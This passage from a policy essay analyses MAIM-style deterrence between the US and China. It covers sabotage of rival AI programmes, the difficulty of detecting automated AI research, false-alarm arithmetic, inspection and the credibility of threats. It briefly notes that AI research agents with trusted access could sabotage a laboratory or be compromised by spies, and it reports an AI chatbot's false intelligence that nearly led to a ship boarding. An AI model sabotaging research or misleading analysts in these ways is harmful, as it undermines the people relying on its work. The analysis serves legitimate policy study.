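| 4.6-fold a year (capacity to run AI agents) | 5½ months | 1 year 6 months |

Smaller losses would set a programme back by only a few months. If its stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, a programme that lost 11% of them, the share of centrifuges that Stuxnet probably reached, would recover in about a month and a half. Recovering from a loss of 27%, the share of the world's computing power at the largest sites in Epoch's data, would take about four months.

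Even a very destructive attack would leave many AI chips intact if it came late enough. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite Epoch's estimate that the world has about 20 million AI chips. If the number doubles every nine months or so, it will reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. Destroying nine tenths of them then would leave as many chips as the world was using in 2026.

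The result depends heavily on how fast the programme can rebuild. The calculation assumes that a programme with half as many chips also adds new ones half as fast. If factories kept delivering as many chips as planned, a programme growing 2.5-fold a year would recover from the loss of half its chips in a little over five months, and from the loss of nine tenths in a little over eight. But the new chips would need buildings, power and cooling, and AWS was still replacing equipment in the Gulf after more than six months. If the attacker also cut off the supply of chips, the programme might not recover until deliveries resumed.

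The illustration also leaves out progress in algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, and that work would continue after an attack, though with fewer chips for experiments. A state developing AI could also shorten the delay by stealing a rival's latest model instead of training its own. If the attacker stole a model, it would gain more ground than the loss of chips alone would give it.

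Repeated attacks would prolong the delay. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, destroying half of the chips every nine months would keep the programme from growing. This would mean a permanent campaign of sabotage or bombing against a country that could retaliate.

Whether a delay is worth having depends on what the threatening state fears. Delaney sets a modest standard, counting China's attacks as effective if they delay American AI by at least six months. If the two countries are only months apart, that delay might prevent one of them from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. But if the threatening state fears that its rival will lose control of an AI system, a delay only postpones the accident, unless governments use the time to make AI safer or agree on limits.

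MIRI doubts that delay alone would deter a government that hopes to dominate the world or fears that someone else will. It thinks the threatening state would probably have to add punishment.

### What players did in tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and other organisations in an imagined crisis. MIRI's essay mentions two about advanced AI, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. In these exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, but both kept making progress, though more slowly. The writer had not yet encountered a scenario in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes could halt AI development.

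MIRI calls this "a limited sample" and does not say how many games it includes. Somebody also has to decide how much damage each act of sabotage does, so even with more games the results would partly reflect what the organisers already believed. The exercises are more useful as evidence of what people might try, and the players' preference for secret sabotage fits the lower stages of MAIM's ladder.

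### AI already installed in weapons

Military AI would be even harder to stop once it was in use. Training a model may take a data centre, but the finished model is a file, and a compact one can run on a chip inside a drone or missile. After an army has copied it into thousands of weapons, an attack on the data centre might prevent an improved version but would not disable the copies already in service. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or find a flaw they all shared.

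Software that sifts intelligence or advises commanders may be easier to interrupt, because it often runs on servers. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked the AWS facility in Bahrain because the facility hosted American military work. AWS declined to comment on the claim. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware, said the strikes might have affected contractors' data and other non-operational data. He said classified government work stays in facilities inside the United States. An enemy would have to attack the American homeland to interrupt that work.

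## Could a government tell when a rival had gone too far?

A government able to stop a rival's AI programme would still have to decide when to act. It might start a conflict over a harmless project if it attacked too early, but if it waited too long, the rival might already have the AI that the government feared. Under MAIM, the clearest red line is the full automation of AI research, so the government would have to find out whether people or machines are doing the research in its rival's laboratories, and how good the machines are at it.

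### What there is to see

Satellites can find large data centres, and spies can estimate how many chips a country has bought. Neither reveals what the chips are computing. A data centre where AI systems are designing their successor may look much the same from outside as one where they are answering customers' questions.

The change from one to the other would also be gradual, so there might be no single event for a spy to report. And a model can become more capable after its main training, because developers can train it further on particular skills or add software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. MIRI points out that developers cannot fully foresee these gains, and that they have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at, for example, finding software vulnerabilities. A foreign agency that stole a complete set of test results would learn what the model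 could do when it was tested, but not much about what it could do six months later.

Advances in algorithms are even harder to detect. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of MAIM published by AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that Hendrycks and colleagues rely too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres as signs of progress, and neglect new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent considerably less on it than American developers spent on their leading models, and attributed this partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and the Trump administrations said they were surprised. The case shows how an estimate based on hardware can go wrong, although R1 was an efficient model that DeepSeek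 had published, not a secret leap past the leading laboratories.

Military AI is hard to observe because it is software inside ordinary equipment. A software update could turn a drone that needs a soldier's permission to fire into one that picks its own targets, without changing the aircraft. A navy's new software for locating submarines might use data from sensors it has had for years, and a rival might learn of the software only from a spy or in a war.

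### Would a recursion be slow and visible?

Arnold raises three further problems. He expects progress to come in spurts, which might be over before a rival saw them clearly. He also expects the work to be scattered. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, and there are more in allied countries, such as Mistral in France. Finally, China may find it easier to watch Western laboratories than the United States does to watch Chinese ones, because security at Western laboratories is lax, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic counterintelligence. However, many Chinese companies publish their models openly, which helps American analysts.

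The last problem he raises is that MAIM relies on espionage, and a spy who can judge how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its secrets. The state building the AI cannot know whether a foreign agency is checking on its programme or trying to overtake it, so it would have good reason to keep spies out, and perhaps to spread false information that made the programme look less advanced.

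Hendrycks has answered that a recursion would be slow enough and large enough to notice. In a post that MIRI quotes, he described thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, and predicted that this would "likely take months and be discernible". David Abecassis thought that getting from a recursion to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja later replied that most projections put it at months to years. These are all forecasts, because no one has run a recursion.

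Even if a recursion took months, the threatening state would need some of that time to detect it and decide how to respond. Suppose the recursion lasted six months, analysts needed three months to become confident that it was happening, and leaders needed one more to decide what to do. The attack would have to succeed within the remaining two months, but the escalation ladder is supposed to start with milder measures and give the rival time to back down.

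The number of AI researchers a rival is running may not help a government much either. Thousands of them would be copies of a program, and the only large object to observe would be the data centre they run in, which the rival might have built anyway. A spy inside the company would have a better chance, because she could notice that her colleagues had stopped choosing the experiments.

A government might be able to spy on a rival's laboratory through its AI research agents. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that these agents have the same access as a trusted employee to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and they worry about sabotage. An intelligence service that compromised such an agent might also learn how much of the research the agent was doing. A laboratory that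 automated its work could then become easier to watch, at least until it noticed the intrusion.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not help a government that has adopted MAIM and needs to know when to act.

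### How much AI research do machines do now?

According to Sarma and colleagues, as of October 2026 no AI system disclosed by a developer sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. On the public evidence, nobody has crossed the line. It is much harder to tell how close the leading companies are, because they measure different things.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. The same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.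 Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to intervene.

Anthropic was estimating a share of the work, while OpenAI was estimating the length of the tasks. A rival government would also want to know whether research was getting faster. In September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its research pace, but on 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation inside Anthropic and estimated that the pace had roughly doubled.

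METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The company let METR's researchers interview staff and see data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and described that number as very uncertain too.

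The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a more dramatic estimate from employees. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The employees had answered with little thought, and individual staff feeling twelve times as productive does not mean that the company works twelve times as fast. A spy who heard such claims in conversation could easily send home an alarming report.

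The estimate also depended on unreleased models. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a recent model, gave a speedup of 1.7 times. The same kind of calculation gave 1.9 times once METR included newer internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could make a case that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. A foreign agency that relied on public releases might have concluded the same.

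In the public version of the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, but thought that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A government that wanted to reassure its rivals would have the same difficulty, because the evidence they needed to check its claims might also help them speed up their own programmes.

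### Disagreement over where the line is

METR's doubling measures speed, whereas the proposed red line concerns who directs the research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter essay by an OpenAI employee who gives only his own views, separates the two. In "weak recursion", a technology helps people make a better version of it, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. In "strong recursion", the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. He considers METR's study good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. He notes that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people still specify them.

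He also questions how much of the result is due to clever AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. But AI systems also use computing power when they do software engineering, experiment design and data analysis inside a company, and every leading laboratory has enormously increased the amount it uses to run models. If he is right, a rival should watch how models are run as closely as how they are trained.

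Experts can disagree about whether a threshold has been met even when it is written down. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Shortly before METR published the findings of its investigation into Anthropic, the company told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose colleagues did the investigation, read their report and the policy and thought Anthropic had apparently met it already. They disagreed even though Anthropic had invited the investigators in. The American and Chinese governments would have to settle the same question as adversaries, with far less information, and one of them might be preparing to attack.

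The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, is trying to make it easier to tell when a rival has gone too far. In *IST launches RSI initiative*, it announced an $875,000 project on recursive self-improvement and acknowledged that there are no agreed signals for when such behaviour should lead to closer monitoring. The project's director, Jackson, considers how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. IST is working with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies. Thresholds that suit them may be of little use to a foreign government, which usually cannot run tests that require access to a rival's model.

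### How often would an alarm be right?

A fairly good warning system can still be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an intelligence agency estimates a 5% chance that a rival has crossed the line. Its methods detect 80% of real crossings, but also give a false alarm in 10% of cases where the rival has not crossed.

In 1,000 such situations, the rival would have crossed the line in 50, and the agency would detect 40 of them. In the other 950 the rival would be innocent, but the agency would raise 95 false alarms. So only 40 of its 135 alarms would be right, or about 30%:

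P(crossed | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

| Change to the illustration | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| The agency detects every real crossing | 34% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 2% | 68% |
| A crossing is less likely to begin with (1%) | 7% |
| A crossing is more likely to begin with (30%) | 77% |
| A second, independent source also raises an alarm | 77% |

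Better detection hardly makes an alarm more reliable, because most alarms come from the many cases in which nothing is wrong. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, and so does a second source, provided it is independent of the first. Two analysts who study the same satellite photographs are likely to make the same mistake.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If the agency made an assessment every month, and its errors were unrelated from one month to the next, a rival that never crossed the line would still have a 72% chance of setting off at least one false alarm within a year.

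A frightened government might attack before it was sure. With a 30% chance that the alarm is right, attacking would reduce the expected harm if missing a real crossing was more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless attack. This assumes that the attack works and ignores any harm from a justified attack. Arnold expects governments to regard a missed breakthrough as a threat to their existence, so they might put the ratio much higher. Even if the agency raised no alarm, there would still be a 1.2% chance of an undetected crossing, so a government that considered a missed crossing 100 times as bad as a needless attack would, by this arithmetic, attack anyway.

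### The Chinese ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. The other news accounts are all based on CNN's, which relies on four anonymous sources. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), so there is no official confirmation.

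The incident took place in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into an AI chatbot. The system combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

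Commanders thought the report was an ordinary one. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and cancelled the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

The mistake concerned cargo rather than a foreign AI programme, and nobody was trying to enforce a red line on AI. But a government watching for a recursion would also rely on analysts who piece together intercepts and public records, and those analysts would probably use AI too. The standard format made a chatbot's guess look as if it had gone through the normal checks, so commanders had no sign that they should doubt it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese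 Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching them.

The officials caught this mistake in time because they had a specific claim about a single ship and could recheck the evidence. Governments have begun wars on bad intelligence about weapons programmes, where the claims were harder to check. An estimate of how far a foreign laboratory has automated its research would be even harder to check.

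### Inspection and the secrets it exposes

The obvious remedy is inspection, which MAIM already includes. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose that governments verify where AI chips are, and they think early research on both methods is promising.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a more detailed example. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint body would compare these records with each country's stock of chips and ask for access when something did not match. The chips might use cryptography to prove how much work they had done without revealing the training method. Each country would get a warning of what the other was doing, and neither would have to limit its AI.

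Such a system would be good at detecting a large, undeclared training run. It would be less useful for detecting a recursion, because much of the work would involve running existing models. Inspectors would have to know what those models were doing, which would require much more access.

The main difficulty is one that Daley takes from the work of Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They argue that arms control is rare because the access that lets a state check on its rival also exposes weaknesses that it could exploit later. The problem would be especially severe under MAIM, because an inspector who learned how a data centre gets its power and cooling would know what a saboteur needs to know.

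The superpowers faced a similar choice in 1963, when they were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements, not seismologists' figures, and that they weighed how much doubt a government should tolerate against the opportunities inspectors would have to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

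Daley's example also assumes that both countries want a warning system. He admits that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the country in front would have little reason to join. MAIM is meant for that situation, and the threat of sabotage would give the leading country a reason to join.

MIRI finds it circular to use the threat to obtain inspections, because the threatening state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A government can see whether a rival has refused to admit inspectors, and could make refusal its red line, but it would then have to be willing to attack without knowing whether the rival was doing anything dangerous. MIRI similarly suggests that the threatening state might have to put other things at risk, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and calls this apparently unprecedented. States would have reason to resist such blackmail.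 Even if they gave in, the threatening state would have to examine very carefully whatever they chose to show.

### Drawing the line at chips and data centres

MIRI proposes an earlier red line that is easier to monitor. A government could forbid its rival to manufacture advanced chips, or to concentrate large numbers of them in data centres. Chip factories are few and big data centres are hard to hide, so the threatening state would no longer have to judge what a model can do or who is directing the research. It would also have more time to respond. MIRI objects that a line at full automation comes as late as possible, when a rival that has not crossed it might be one step from a decisive strategic advantage.

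An earlier red line would also change what counts as a false alarm. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. That would be a disastrous misreading if the red line were full automation of research. But if the red line were the stockpile itself, the United States would be right that China had crossed it, even though the purpose was innocent.

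The line would forbid innocent projects as well as dangerous ones, and MIRI accepts that this would delay some benefits of advanced AI. *Iron Makes Iron* gives examples of such benefits, although it argues against bans on using AI to improve AI, not against limits on chips. It predicts that better AI will bring new materials and a revolution in medicine. It adds that AI companies depend on capable models for their safety work, including monitoring other AI systems.

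Governments could try to keep more of these benefits by setting the limit above what ordinary commercial services need. But as algorithms improve, a fixed limit would gradually let dangerous projects through. Yudkowsky's proposal to lower the limit over time would avoid this, but it would forbid data centres that were legal when built.

The line would also come late in another sense, because dozens of very large AI data centres already exist. Forbidding such sites might have been deterrence ten years ago, but today it would be compellence, because states would have to give up sites they already have. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest moving to earlier lines in stages. States would first accept some transparency, then use it to enforce stricter limits with a wider margin of safety. But even the first stage would require a state to give its rivals some access to its AI programme.

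## Would a government carry out the threat, and would the rival give way?

A government that detects a recursion in a rival's laboratories and can interrupt it might still hold back for fear of retaliation. The rival might also press on despite the threat, because it wants superintelligence more than it fears an attack.

Game theorists analyse a confrontation like this backwards from its last move, when the threatening state chooses whether to attack. Before that, the developing state chooses whether to race or stop. If it can work out that its rival would not attack, it has no reason to stop, whatever the rival has announced.

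### When an attack would be worth the risk

In the simplest version, the threatening state attacks only if the harm it expects to prevent exceeds the harm it expects to cause:

(chance that the attack works) × (chance of disaster otherwise) × (loss from the disaster) > expected cost of attacking

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their proportions matter. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100, and an attack has an even chance of working and a 10% risk of starting a war that would cause the threatening state a loss of 200. The expected loss from attacking is then 20. If the government puts the chance of disaster at 30%, an attack should prevent an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15, so the government does not attack. At 50%, an attack should prevent a loss of 25, so it does. The decision changes at 40%, where the expected loss prevented equals the expected loss from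 attacking.

The chance of disaster depends partly on how likely the intelligence is to be right. In the earlier example of a warning system, only about 30% of alarms were right. In this illustration, a government relying on one such alarm would not attack, even if it was certain that a real recursion would end in disaster.

| Change to the illustration | Chance of disaster above which an attack is worthwhile |
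|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The attack works 80% of the time | 25% |
| The loss is 200 instead of 100 | 20% |
| The risk of war is 20% | 80% |
| The risk of war is 30% | Never worthwhile |
| Covert sabotage that works 20% of the time, with a 1% risk of war | 10% |

The threat becomes more believable as the rival's programme advances, because the chance of disaster rises. It is therefore most believable late in the programme, when little time is left to carry it out. A state developing AI that hears the threat years in advance can reasonably expect to make a good deal of progress before the threatening government would act.

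Even late in the programme, the threat may not be believable, because the rival will have had time to disperse its data centres. If that cut the attack's chance of working from 50% to 30%, the tipping point would rise from 40% to 67%. A government that thought disaster 50% likely would then attack before the dispersal but not after it. A government that sees the dispersal under way therefore has a reason to attack earlier than the table suggests, although on weaker evidence.

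Covert sabotage passes the test much sooner than missile strikes do, because it is unlikely to start a war. The lowest stages of MAIM's ladder are therefore the most believable, but they also do the least damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, acknowledges that better surveillance may make covert sabotage impossible. That would leave only missile strikes, and in the illustration a government that expected a 30% risk of war would never order one.

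*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's research agenda, describes a "threat of sabotage" regime but lists as an open question whether world leaders would pursue aggressive sabotage at all. MIRI also worries that governments are too slow to develop the methods in time. Delaney points out that states already hack one another routinely, but that striking a rival's civilian AI projects with missiles is far outside current norms. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology, and that norms change when strategic conditions do. They are probably right about the preparations, but a president or party leader would have to order the attack, and the existence of a plan is weak evidence that either would use it.

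### What the developing state would gain by going ahead

The developing state has its own sum to do. Racing is worth

(1 − *qs*)*G* − *qP* − *c*

where *q* is the chance that the rival attacks, *s* is the chance that an attack succeeds, *G* is the value of the prize, *P* is any punishment beyond the loss of the project, and *c* is what the programme costs. The first part is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. Let the prize be worth 100, the programme cost 10, and stopping be worth 0.

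A threat of pure denial adds no punishment, so *P* is 0 and the state will stop only if *qs* exceeds 0.9. That would require, for example, about a 95% chance that the rival attacks and about a 95% chance that the attack succeeds. If the chance of attack is 60% and the chance of success is 50%, racing is worth 70 − 10 = 60 before any punishment. The punishment would then have to exceed 100, the full value of the prize, to make stopping the better choice.

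This arithmetic underlies an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr at RAND. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, halting an AI programme would involve "essentially the same costs" as suffering a MAIM attack, because the state loses the programme either way. A state that stops is certain to lose the prize. If it races and suffers a successful attack, it loses only the 10 it spent on the attempt in addition, so it may as well try. David Abecassis made a similar argument.

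The objection is strongest against covert sabotage that ruins a training run and leaves everything else intact, and weaker against an attack that destroys data centres. A state that stops voluntarily can still use its chips to run commercial AI services, a business it would lose if its data centres were destroyed. The programme's cost also matters, because if it were 40 instead of 10, denial alone would be enough to deter the rival once *qs* exceeded 0.6.

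| Change to the illustration | Punishment needed to make stopping the better choice |
|---|---|
| None (60% chance of attack, 50% chance of success) | More than 100 |
| The chance of attack is 90% | More than 50 |
| The chance of success is 90% | More than 60 |
| The prize is worth 200 | More than 217 |
| Stopping costs 50, because the state expects its rival to overtake it | More than 183 |
| Stopping brings a reward worth 30 | More than 50 |

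A reward worth 30 has the same effect here as raising the chance of attack from 60% to 90%, without the added risk of war. Fear of falling behind makes deterrence harder, because a state that believes its rival will keep racing needs a far worse punishment to make it stop.

The same formula gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that a threat might still slow a racer or push it towards safer methods. Suppose the developing state could pursue a smaller prize, worth 60, by a slower method in which people still direct the research. The programme would again cost 10, but the rival would attack it only 10% of the time. Without punishment, the recursion is worth 60 and the slower method 47. The slower method becomes better once the punishment exceeds 26, about a quarter of what it would take to make the state stop altogether.

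Redirecting a rival to a slower method may therefore be much easier than stopping it. But the threatening state must be able to tell the two methods apart, because if it attacked both equally often, the developing state would have no reason to choose the slower one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to argue that the danger of an accident would not restrain the developing state, and compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state that strikes first wins *V* if it destroys the enemy's arsenal, which happens with probability π, and suffers damage *D* if it fails. If the attempt itself costs *I*, striking is worthwhile only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π. This threshold rises with *D*, so a state has less reason to strike first when the resulting war would be worse. With an attempt that costs 10, damage of 1,000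 and an even chance of success, *V* would have to exceed 1,020. If the chance of success were only 10%, it would have to exceed 9,100.

In the AI race, by contrast, the disaster could come from either side's system. If its rival goes ahead, a state is no safer for holding back, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision. But if both states could stop together, each would reduce the danger by stopping, which is an argument for threats that restrain both sides. *Against racing to AGI* similarly distinguishes a race, in which each side tries to slow the other, from mutual deterrence, in which both slow down.

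### How a government could make its threat more believable

The developing state has to guess how its rival weighs the risks. If it knew exactly, it would know whether an attack was coming, and *q* would be either 0 or 1. The threatening state can influence that guess by showing how much it cares, or by changing its own situation so that attacking becomes the better option.

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes backing down damaging or impossible, as when a general burns the bridge behind his own army. Karl Mueller of RAND discusses several in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The most extreme is an automated response, like the doomsday machine that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined. If a government used such a device against a rival's AI programme, every false alarm would trigger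 an attack.

Schelling suggested a less drastic approach, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that threatens to start a war deliberately may not be believed, because the war would hurt it too. It can more credibly threaten to do something that *might* lead to war. In the illustration, no government would accept a certain loss of 200 to avoid a loss of 100, but a step with a 5% risk of the same war carries an expected loss of only 10. Four such steps create a total risk of about 19% if their risks are independent. The rival faces this growing risk as well, and has to decide how much of it to accept for the sake of the project. The upper stages of MAIM's ladder would work this way, because nobody could be sure that a cyberattack on a power plant would stay limited.

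The political scientist James Fearon, who wrote another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side may win if it cares more about the outcome. A state that expected superintelligence to end its independence might well outbid a rival that only wanted to be first. But the rival may also think its independence is at stake, because it expects to be the victim if it stops, and then both sides would keep accepting more risk.

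Fearon also developed the main theory of how leaders make public threats credible. In articles published in 1994 and 1997, he argued that a leader who makes a threat openly and then backs down is punished politically at home, which is known as an audience cost. Making such a threat is called "tying hands". In the illustration, a government that thought disaster 30% likely preferred not to attack by a margin of 5, so an audience cost of 6 would lead it to attack. Fearon contrasted this with "sunk costs", which a government pays whatever it does later, such as the expense of building a weapon. Mobilising troops does both, because the government spends money at once and also improves its chances in a war. Preparing a cyberattack could do both as well, but the rival would have to learn about the preparations.

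In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence that audience costs had influenced events. They gave several reasons. Leaders avoid threats that unambiguously commit them. Citizens care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said, and they care about national honour whether or not the leader made a threat. Authoritarian governments also don't interpret a democratic leader's public threats as the theory assumes, which is a particular problem for an American president trying to influence China.

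More recent experience supports their doubts. Mueller finds many examples in the past decade of American and Russian leaders failing to carry out explicit threats. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, and thinks the United States might mistake a genuine Chinese threat for another bluff. China could reduce that risk by starting with mild sabotage and escalating gradually. Evidence that a government had good reasons of its own to bomb data centres would probably add more to its credibility than a public vow to do so.

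The developing state can also commit to retaliating. If its commitment convinced the rival that the risk of war was 20% rather than 10%, the rival would attack only if it thought disaster more than 80% likely. Delaney recommends such a commitment to readers who would rather see the United States race than submit to MAIM. But Mueller points out that retaliation is a poor deterrent to an attacker who expects to remain unidentified, so the commitment would be less effective against covert sabotage.

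Hendrycks and his co-authors propose keeping data centres far from cities, which would make an attack less likely to escalate and therefore easier to threaten. Mueller mentions the opposite tactic, in which a state places likely targets close to civilians to make escalation seem more likely. A government that expected threats against its AI programme might be tempted to do this, even though it is callous.

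### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

A threatening state might not need to attack if its rival could convincingly promise never to abuse superintelligence. Fearon explained in 1995 why such promises often fail, and Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006. When power is shifting quickly, two states can go to war even though both know all the facts and would prefer a settlement. The state gaining power cannot bind itself to honour the settlement once it is strong enough to break it.

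Suppose two states equally share something worth 100. If the threatening state attacks now, the war will leave each of them with 30. If it waits, its rival will become dominant. The rival sincerely offers to keep the equal division, since 50 is better than 30, but once dominant it could take 90 and nobody could stop it. The threatening state therefore expects to end up with 10 if it waits, so it attacks to get 30. Better intelligence would not help, because the two states already understand each other perfectly.

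Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to an American lead in AI, asking how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use the lead to threaten their survival. They find two difficulties. First, superintelligence would change the incentives, so a penalty that seems heavy today might be trivial to a country whose economy had grown enormously. Second, intentions change, because elections replace leaders and power might change those who stay in office.

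Audience costs would be a weak safeguard in these conditions. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefited, and foreign governments would no longer be able to punish anyone. Spending money to show good intentions would not help much either. An aggressive state has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack before it becomes dominant, so it would be at least as willing to pay.

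Patell and Guest see more promise in placing assets in escrow, to be forfeited if the United States broke its word. However, the deposit would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, and governments have little experience with such arrangements. Patell and Guest also consider building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, which would remove the option of aggression rather than penalise it. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and other countries would have to be sure that there was no second, unrestricted system in a secret data centre. A restricted AI might also still do ordinary research that led to new weapons, or help to build a successor without the restriction. Delaney considers a rule that would also make the AI block such successors, but thinks the United States might be unwilling to accept such a strict limit.

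Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about such promises than Hendrycks and Khoja, because they think most governments would be uncertain whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States would gain one, and whether it would use that advantage against them. A promise might then have to reduce their fear only a little. In the first illustration, a government would attack if it thought disaster was 50% likely but not if it thought disaster was 39% likely, so a partly believed promise could be enough to prevent an attack. The promise also might not have to last for ever if other countries expected to catch up.

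The state that stops its programme also needs a promise that its rival will limit its own. If the rival keeps racing, it may become dominant instead, and would then have no obligation to the state that stopped first. Delaney expects China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown, since attacking American projects while racing ahead with Chinese ones would invite escalation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the competition as a series of games between the two countries and finds that shared risks can create conditions for cooperation. Limits on both sides therefore have a better chance of success than a threat that only one side has to obey. But each government would still need to check that the other was complying, and inspection is difficult.

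### A 25% chance that MAIM works?

Delaney has tried to put a number on the whole confrontation. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China makes the threats. His version of the argument has three premises:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone. (70%)
2. If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. (60%)
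3. If both of these happen, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. (60%)

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. The percentages are his personal judgements, based on the published arguments and his own additions.

On the first premise, he expects China to understand AI better as the technology becomes more powerful, but thinks Chinese leaders may find talk of decisive advantages too futuristic. On the second, both the strategic logic and the psychological and institutional obstacles seem strong to him. The third rests mainly on the view that Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. He adds that an American government could save face by attributing a slowdown to its own safety concerns. One counterargument he lists is that hawks might treat any concession as weakness.

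Delaney describes the premises as "largely independent", but they don't need to be. He defines the second as conditional on the first, and the third as conditional on both, so their probabilities can be multiplied even if the events are related. The validity of the result depends on whether his 60% for the third premise describes the United States in general or only in cases where China has chosen to attack. These probabilities could differ because, as he notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

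China is more likely to attack and the United States to back down if China can partly tell whether the American government is cautious or determined. Suppose each type is equally likely, and a cautious government would back down 90% of the time and a determined one 30%, which averages 60%. Suppose also that China attacks a cautious government 85% of the time and a determined one 35%, which also averages 60%. China then attacks and the United States backs down in 43.5% of cases, compared with 36% if the two decisions were unrelated. This raises the overall estimate from 25% to about 30%.

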